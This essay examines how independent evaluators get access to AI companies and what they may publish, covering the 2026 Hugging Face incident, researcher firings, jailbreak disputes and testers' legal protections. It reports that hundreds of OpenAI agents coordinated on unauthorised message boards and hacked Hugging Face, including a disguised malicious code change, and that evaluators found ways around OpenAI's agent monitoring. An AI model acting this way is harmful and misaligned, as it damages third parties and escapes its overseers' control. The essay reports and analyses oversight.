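An evaluator can be financially independent of AI companies and still depend on them for access. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR, one of the reviewers of gpt-oss, takes no money from AI companies and lives on donations and grants from public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. But METR can study a company's internal models only if the company gives it access. Payment is the most obvious test of independence but probably not the most important, since a paid evaluator that can publish freely may tell the public more than an unpaid one that needs permission to publish.

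### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

When OpenAI explained its outside testing in November 2025, it published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. The company offers to pay all of them. It normally gives them models it intends to release, and provides deeper access when it thinks a safety question requires it. The scope of their work varies. Outside laboratories testing GPT-5 could use their own methods, while the gpt-oss reviewers could only suggest changes that OpenAI could make quickly.

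The strictest terms concern publication. An evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research or teaching if it discloses nothing confidential and gets OpenAI's written approval in advance. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and to check facts. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published after such a review, but OpenAI, the company being tested, still has the final say.

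The agreement defines confidential information to include the output of any model version that the public doesn't have when the evaluator wants to publish. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that an early snapshot gives dangerous advice, and OpenAI releases a better-behaved version in June. Under a literal reading, the March result stays confidential after the launch because the public never received that snapshot. The public could learn how the released model behaves but not how much it had changed. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an evaluator needs permission even to describe its own restrictions.

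One excerpt, apparently from a different contract, is less restrictive and ends confidentiality for most information two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so there may be no single evaluator who signed all of them.

### The passage METR removed

METR's review of gpt-oss is an example of these terms in practice. METR had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval, and says its conclusions stayed the same. It made one material edit, which was to remove a passage about differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR had pointed out these differences when discussing its request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI asked for the removal because it regards drafts as confidential.

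A company can reasonably keep its drafts confidential, since people write careless things in them. But comparing a draft with the final text is one of the few ways an outsider can tell whether criticism changed anything. METR could still say which of its recommendations it thought OpenAI had carried out. It couldn't show readers both the draft and the final text for the item it was least satisfied with. Readers know that a passage is missing only because METR said so in a footnote.

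METR has since made such notices a habit. At the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Readers have to take this on trust, but it is much better than an undisclosed gap.

### Who saw what after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that the models were its own. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes outsiders who could mostly only ask questions at that point. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, posted 13 points he wanted explored, including whether the two models involved had colluded. A security company, Penligent,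 listed eight things OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

Within a week Greenblatt was at OpenAI's offices reading the records with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, reported that roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Instances of both models took part. Greenblatt could therefore answer his own question a month after posting it, which he probably couldn't have done without access.

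Following METR's usual policy, the investigators took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions. Six closely matched questions from a proposal that METR had published the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out two other topics in METR's proposal, how such behaviour arises in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Some relevant events fell outside the dates, since agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The public therefore got an independent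 account of what the agents did during the attack, but had to rely on OpenAI to learn why the company hadn't stopped them and whether it had fixed the problem.

The researchers' access improved as the work went on. They were originally to spend two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI's staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which they already had. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their writers and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too.

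The investigators' dependence on OpenAI's software was more awkward. Nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but couldn't rule that out.

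OpenAI could redact any non-public information before publication. It limited the report to 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' written reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also withheld some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. The investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing else important to them. But they admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

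OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its analysis. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking it was not part of their assignment.

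### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on AI safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case, and on an agreement between companies to preserve their ability to monitor what AI models are thinking. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development until safety work catches up, and more than a thousand staff at AI companies had signed a July letter that used the term.

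Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and without details, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Associated Press (2026) reported that, according to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

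Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports her account that she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. The reason she was given didn't involve outside safety groups, but she too thinks the reasons were pretexts and that the message to colleagues was not to work closely with such groups.

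OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it has never fired anyone for raising them, and that it is very forgiving of honest mistakes. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it keeps most employment matters private and that arguing in public wouldn't resolve anything.

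In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety staff go on talking to outsiders. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed. The researchers also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, so that employees know what is allowed.

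The two accounts conflict about motive, but they overlap more than they seem to. OpenAI may have fired Korbak over information it believes he gave METR improperly, and he would reasonably describe that as being fired for how he communicated with METR. Nobody has publicly established what information was involved, which rules the three broke, whether METR received anything it shouldn't have, or whether OpenAI would have treated less critical employees the same way. Three people have given specific accounts under their own names, while OpenAI has made a general accusation without evidence. That favours the researchers somewhat, but employers often have legal reasons to say little. thezvi noted that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's track record. That record is a reason for suspicion but isn't evidence about this case. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak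 told it, declined to comment.

The firings matter for evaluators even if OpenAI was right to fire the employees. Evaluators on short visits learn where to look from employees who are willing to talk, and some employees will stop talking if they can't tell which conversations are safe.

### The arrangements of October and November

On September 12, before the firings, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised them "employee-like access". Later that month the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that called for independent evaluation but left the details to private negotiation.

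Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The ideas they discussed included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone from evaluating two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, which would be a real change from its 2025 contracts.

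The terms that the two companies later announced differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Levels of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own post-training alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff on an approved list | Selected models, tests and documents; staff approved in advance |
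| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of these on access and publication. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the model's architecture by default because evaluators may also work for competitors. METR keeps the team's work separate even from its other staff who work with Anthropic on different projects.

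Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which officials work inside large banks, but conceded that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that regulators place examiners in banks, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that big banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and that six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents. He may have a commercial interest in more auditing, but the Hugging Face investigators' trouble with their transcripts suggests he is right about the volume of reading.

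Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker terms. It can comment on reports by firms it hasn't worked with before, and those reports need its approval. Its criteria for an independent evaluator include no financial dependence on Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with its choice of Faculty. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together.

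At OpenAI, METR is assessing one very large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked like contract work and observed that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said what it is paying any of them.

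Conversation is the most tightly controlled part of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo. If an engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that somebody switched off a monitoring program for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an engineer who isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors also can't read Slack, where employees talk to each other.

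There is a decent argument for OpenAI's rule, since claims made over lunch can be wrong and the company has a fair interest in keeping gossip out of a safety report. The rule also gives an outsider something to publish when the company refuses to answer, which the 2025 terms didn't obviously do. But it falls well short of what Altman promised. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all.

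### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's documents for months before its staff got desks at the company. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR also assessed whether the redactions in the public version were justified, which gave readers a second opinion on passages they couldn't see. In March, METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one covering the report's February 11 text and the other its March 3 text. METR (2026) did the same in May for the section of another Anthropic report on AI automating research, and said it expected the public text to change as its updated review described.

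These revisions are the clearest sign that Anthropic's documents changed during outside review, and METR published appendices on how its two versions differ. METR's criticism may well have prompted some of the changes. But they were changes to Anthropic's account of its risks, and improving that account doesn't by itself make a model safer.

METR published its harshest judgement on October 20, 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the new access. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate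 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reduced this to a heading stating that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

The second half of that heading is easy to misread as reassurance. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable of great harm, it will rise as they improve, and Anthropic's methods may not show when. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced any change in response to the October review.

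A later METR investigation into how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows the problem with redaction more clearly. METR concluded that AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning behind the conclusions.

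### Whether access buys silence

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that this access comes at a cost. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Even without hiding anything, it can respond to that risk by choosing a milder word or leaving out a doubtful point.

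METR's record is evidence against the blunt version of this argument. It reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined a criminal-looking attack, and it publicly called Anthropic's safety reasoning inadequate while METR staff were working in Anthropic's building. Individual evaluators also kept some freedom. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

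The milder version of the claim holds, because the investigators themselves admitted that worries about deterring companies had affected their judgement calls. Evaluators can also have less freedom to publish on one job than on another. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found ways around the monitoring and gave the company a 61-page report. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public got a broad summary, and that this time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

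I think limiting an evaluation's scope protects a company more than redacting the report does. Evaluators can often point to a redacted paragraph, but a question excluded by the contract leaves them much less to point to. In the Hugging Face case, the excluded questions included whether OpenAI's safeguards were any good. Evaluators can publish a list of what they weren't allowed to investigate, as Wijk and colleagues did, but those questions remain unanswered.

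The argument that outsiders can't judge without access holds for how a company trains and supervises models it hasn't released, but much less for products on sale. Only someone inside could have read the agents' transcripts or noticed, as METR reported in October, that the examples Anthropic withheld made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. But Aonan Guan showed without a contract that coding agents leaked keys, and journalists found without one that chatbots misquoted them. Even in the Hugging Face case, the first public disclosure came from the victim, which had its own records.

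More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. The demands are sensible, but companies can decline them, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with no uniform rules binding either side. Until such rules exist, the best test of whether evaluators withhold criticism in return for access would be to compare what they wrote privately with what they published. If METR's gpt-oss agreement contained the two-year clause, METR could start describing the differences between OpenAI's drafts in the summer of 2027, unless OpenAI regards them as a trade secret.

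## When criticism is treated as an attack

Evaluators under contract know the rules before they start. Most other critics have agreed nothing with the developer, so when they find something embarrassing, the company can treat them as helpful, mistaken or hostile. A developer that objects usually does so in one of four ways, or several at once:

| Response | What the developer says or does | What could settle the dispute |
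|---|---|---|
| Disputes the facts | Says the fault doesn't exist or is smaller than the critic claims | Somebody else repeats the test |
| Disputes the method | Says the critic found the fault in a way that reveals little about normal use | Figures on how often ordinary users meet it |
| Disputes the motive | Says the critic is a rival, an opponent in court or somebody's paid agent | Funding records, though these can't show whether the fault is real |
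| Takes legal or punitive action | Sues, demands documents, closes an account or fires an employee | A court, or an independent person applying written rules |

People in any technical field argue about facts and method. Anthropic did so when it objected that testers had got some of Claude's answers about voting through the developer interface, a claim the testers could check. A developer that questions a critic's motives or punishes the critic is no longer arguing about the system. That can be justified, because some critics do behave badly, but it can be hard to tell whether a punishment is retaliation. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who called it retaliation, while the company described it as ordinary discipline.

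### When "attack" is a fair description

Four tests help to decide whether a developer is right to call a critic an attacker:

1. Unauthorised access: did the critic get into something closed to them, such as staff messages or another customer's data? Typing strange prompts into your own account doesn't count.
2. Harm to others: did anybody outside the dispute lose something, such as the privacy of their contact details?
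3. Concealment: did the critic hide what they did from people who needed to know? A researcher who keeps a fault quiet until the company has fixed it is doing the opposite.
4. Breach of agreed rules: did the critic break conditions that they had accepted?

The last test is the weakest by itself, because the developer writes the terms of service and can forbid the testing that would expose its faults. Breaking into a company's systems and hiding it is like burglary. It is more serious than only breaking the terms of service, which is a breach of a contract that may itself be unreasonable.

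All four tests are about the critic's conduct, so they can't show whether the criticism is true. A competitor who wants a developer to fail can still find a real vulnerability, and the developer should check the claim as well as respond to any misconduct. Motive matters mainly when readers have to take the critic's word for something, such as how serious a fault is or what an unnamed source said.

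### The New York Times and the word "hacked"

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the paper's articles without permission. As evidence, it attached examples of GPT-4 producing Times articles nearly word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case and told him that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

OpenAI said that the New York Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the "highly anomalous results", and had got them by exploiting a bug, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). It also said that the prompts were deceptive and "blatantly" broke OpenAI's terms of use (TorrentFreak, 2024). OpenAI mocked the paper's "famously rigorous journalistic standards" and, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt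 Hacking for Articles* (2024), referred to the "contrived attacks of its hired gun".

The Times's side answered that OpenAI "bizarrely mischaracterizes as 'hacking'" what was simply use of OpenAI's products, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). In March the newspaper told the court that it could extract memorised stories by entering only the first few words or sentences of an article, and complained that OpenAI was treating the detection of a theft as the wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024)).

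By the four tests, "hacked" was the wrong word. The Times's tester used OpenAI's public product and got back the Times's own articles, so nobody else lost anything. The prompts may have deceived a language model, but the Times disclosed the results in a public lawsuit. The remaining test is the terms of use, which the tester may well have broken. Insurance Journal notes that OpenAI did not accuse the paper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

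OpenAI's complaint about method is stronger than its choice of word. If ChatGPT reproduces an article only once in thousands of tries, few people will use it to avoid paying for a subscription. But the low rate matters only for some of the Times's claims. One successful extraction is enough to show that a model has stored an article, but the Times would need evidence from ordinary readers to show that ChatGPT replaces the newspaper. The Times's point about short prompts helps a little, since readers who hit a paywall have usually seen an article's opening sentences, though a simple prompt can still fail most of the time.

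OpenAI also never denied that the model had produced the text. It blamed unintended "regurgitation" (a model repeating its training data) and hallucination, said it was working to fix both, and described the bug as one it had "committed to addressing". In the same document, OpenAI denounced the people who had demonstrated the bug.

In 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead and dismissed some lesser ones. He had no hacking claim to decide, and no court appears to have adopted OpenAI's description.

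### What the law lets a good-faith tester do

OpenAI's use of the word "hack" worried researchers because they do much the same thing as the Times's tester. Anyone looking for jailbreaks almost has to break the terms of service, which forbid the outputs they are trying to get. The terms are a contract, so a company can close the account and in principle sue.

Breaking a contract isn't normally a crime. The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, however bad his reason. By the same logic, a person who misuses a chatbot through their own account faces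 much less legal risk under the Act than one who reads a stranger's chats. Some risk remains because the court left open whether a written policy can ever limit access in the way a password does.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers testing a chatbot for racial bias, which isn't security research in the usual sense.

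Copyright law also forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exceptions every three years, and one of them protects good-faith security research. In 2024 it recommended against a similar exception for research into bias and other harms in AI systems. Its main reason was that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exception to copyright law wouldn't remove.

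Account bans are probably a more common problem than lawsuits. Suing an academic is rare and looks terrible, but an automated system can ban an account in a second without anyone at the company making a decision about research. The ban can end a study halfway through. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher, and his colleagues therefore proposed two commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest, provided that researchers follow the usual practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts.

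Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic left the decision about what counts as good faith to their own "sole discretion". Under those terms, a company that is angry with a researcher can withdraw the promised protection just when the researcher needs it. A university or another neutral body could decide instead, but companies would then have to tolerate some research they consider abusive.

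In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers what happens to a report after it is written. They wanted a standard form for reporting AI flaws, agreed rules of engagement for testers, and companies willing to accept reports about more than security. They also proposed a central body to pass each report to every company it affects. That would help with jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models, because a report made for a bounty usually reaches only the company that pays it.

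Companies have since moved some way in this direction. OpenAI invites reports from "hackers acting in good faith". In March 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the definition of a vulnerability. In the summer of 2025, it had sent most reports of such risks to an unpaid form. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a safe-harbour text for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue over it.

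These are improvements, but the protections are optional, and most of the vendors the Edinburgh researchers studied in 2025 didn't mention AI faults in their policies.

### A startup inside Anthropic's business systems

A safe harbour depends on the tester staying within the agreed limits, and in October 2026 Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed about whether Cathedral had done so. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. It took part in a programme on HackerOne through which Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems and pays for some of what they find. In under 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents found ways to reach salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. The agents got in through software that other companies supply to Anthropic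 for sales, personnel and IT work (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of these systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral hadn't reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, the company also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to its suppliers'. Anthropic presumably meant this as reassurance, but a real attacker would also have turned to the suppliers. "Security maturity is capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with", the security specialist Jacob Krell told TechRadar, in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic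 in 12 hours*.

The two sides also disagree about Cathedral's behaviour. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the intrusion's implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted practice. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the charge of incomplete disclosure, because someone can access very little data and still not report all of it.

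The access test gives a mixed result because Anthropic had invited Cathedral to look for weaknesses but could hardly give permission on behalf of the companies whose software contained them. The Korean reporters 서 and 최 (2026) report in *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* that Anthropic considers the access unauthorised, although Cathedral was taking part in the company's research programme at the time. The exposed records included about 100 Korean business accounts, with names, email addresses, account numbers, and usage and spending figures. Cathedral has confirmed in writing that it deleted the data and won't use it. The harm was therefore small, but it fell on people who had not agreed to the access.

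Whether Cathedral's work counts as an attack should depend on whether it concealed anything. Cathedral reported the weaknesses to Anthropic and to the makers of the software, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the original Washington Post report, and thieves don't do that. If Cathedral also left out some of what its agents did, Anthropic is right to complain, because a company that doesn't know where an intruder has been can't be sure what to repair. Nobody outside the two companies can tell yet whether it did. The alleged breach of the rules is the same omission, so it shouldn't be counted separately.

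The fault isn't in dispute. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. According to Inc. Russia, he thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with its software suppliers and that the company could have done better. Cathedral's report circulated in the government, where an unnamed official remarked that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. Cathedral has an obvious interest in alarming people, since it sells security to at least three federal agencies and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in calming them, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

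Anthropic's practical response was sensible whoever is right about the rules. It cut off Cathedral's access on October 10, the day it noticed the intrusion and two days after the intrusion began. It disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had closed the holes, and it said it would keep strengthening its security and monitoring of outside software. Anthropic took these steps while also objecting to the tester. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real measure of the repair would be independent verification that the routes in are closed.

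The dispute about Cathedral's manners also has little to do with what Anthropic owed its customers. South Korean law gives a company 72 hours to report certain leaks of personal data. *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고* (서 and 최, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Korean regulator on October 31, 21 days after it noticed the intrusion, and told its business customers on November 7. The regulator opened a formal investigation on November 10. Anthropic may have needed time to work out whose data had leaked, but it didn't answer the reporters' questions.

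OpenAI, by contrast, later announced a partnership in which Cathedral's researchers would help test its infrastructure, and said it would quadruple its payments for critical findings, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. This doesn't clear Cathedral of Anthropic's charge, and OpenAI may have enjoyed the comparison with a competitor. But agreeing in advance on what the agents may touch, and what Cathedral must report afterwards, could prevent much of this argument.

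### Subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to several nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a three-person group that had opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more ordinary company. Encode had also worked to pass SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. In an account reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the order as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about the bill.

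At the time, OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said there was "quite a lot more to the story". According to The Decoder, the company wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and serving a subpoena through a sheriff was standard procedure. Kwon also said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards, but The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes the company as having publicly fought the bill.

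It is fair to ask who funds a critic, and a group that secretly took a competitor's money while posing as independent would fail the test of concealment. But OpenAI's demands went well beyond funding. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, said he had to hand over all communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. If the company had just asked whether Musk funded him, he said, he would have replied "man I wish". Lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to get, but it is hard to see how Encode's conversations about a safety bill would help OpenAI defend itself against Musk.

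The subpoenas were a burden whatever the documents contained. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover his group because of press reports about its subpoena. Former employees may also be slower to talk to a nonprofit once they know the company's lawyers could read the messages.

If OpenAI had been right and Musk had paid for everything, the public would have had good reason to read the nonprofits' statements more carefully. But it would still have had to decide whether the restructuring was a good idea and whether AI companies should publish safety information, and knowing who funded the nonprofits wouldn't have helped much with either question.

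### What developers have reason to fear

Companies can be quick to see enemies because some people do attack them. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near the house, though it is unclear whether they were aiming at Altman. The previous November, OpenAI had told its staff to shelter in place because a man had threatened to attack them, according to *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026).

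The firebombing suspect had a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI. Some people online therefore blamed "doomers", people who think AI might destroy humanity. Many AI researchers hold that view and are not violent, and a violent man's agreement is no evidence against it. A developer's security staff and researchers could start to group peaceful people who hold this view with violent ones.

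Spying is a real danger too. Tangermann recalls that in October 2026 police arrested a man accused of bugging a conference room that OpenAI's executives use. The man has pleaded not guilty. In April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, outsiders accessed the model without permission.

Fortune (2026), which reported the breach, had earlier revealed that Mythos existed after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database. Anthropic was probably unhappy about both the breach and the disclosure, but they are easy to tell apart using the four tests. The outsiders used a model that Anthropic had closed to them, while Fortune read and reported on publicly accessible information.

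That distinction is harder to make at the time, because a security team watching a stranger copy files can't tell whether the stranger is a spy or a researcher who plans to file a report. It is right to cut off access first and investigate afterwards, as Anthropic did with Cathedral, but public accusations can wait until somebody has read the report.

Good intentions also don't prevent harm, as the developers themselves have found. Chowdhary recalls that in July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during the company's tests. Anthropic presumably meant no harm, but the owners of those systems hadn't agreed to a test.

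### The withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest models

What happened to Anthropic in June 2026 is the best argument for a developer that wants to keep its critics at a distance. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the first publicly available model of the Mythos class. Before the release, its staff and outside researchers had looked for jailbreaks. It had also said publicly that no developer could yet stop them all, and that it aimed to make them "either narrow" or very expensive to produce.

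Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models for its own customers, then found a jailbreak. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, a call from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy and worries about Chinese access to Mythos reportedly panicked the Trump administration. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on July 1.

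People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the jailbreak got Fable to write proofs of concept, small programs that show a weakness is real. Security teams routinely write them to check whether a fix has worked. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and judged that they involved prompts meant to support defensive work and did not show mass exploitation of the model. She also thought Anthropic could not fix the problem without making the model less useful to defenders.

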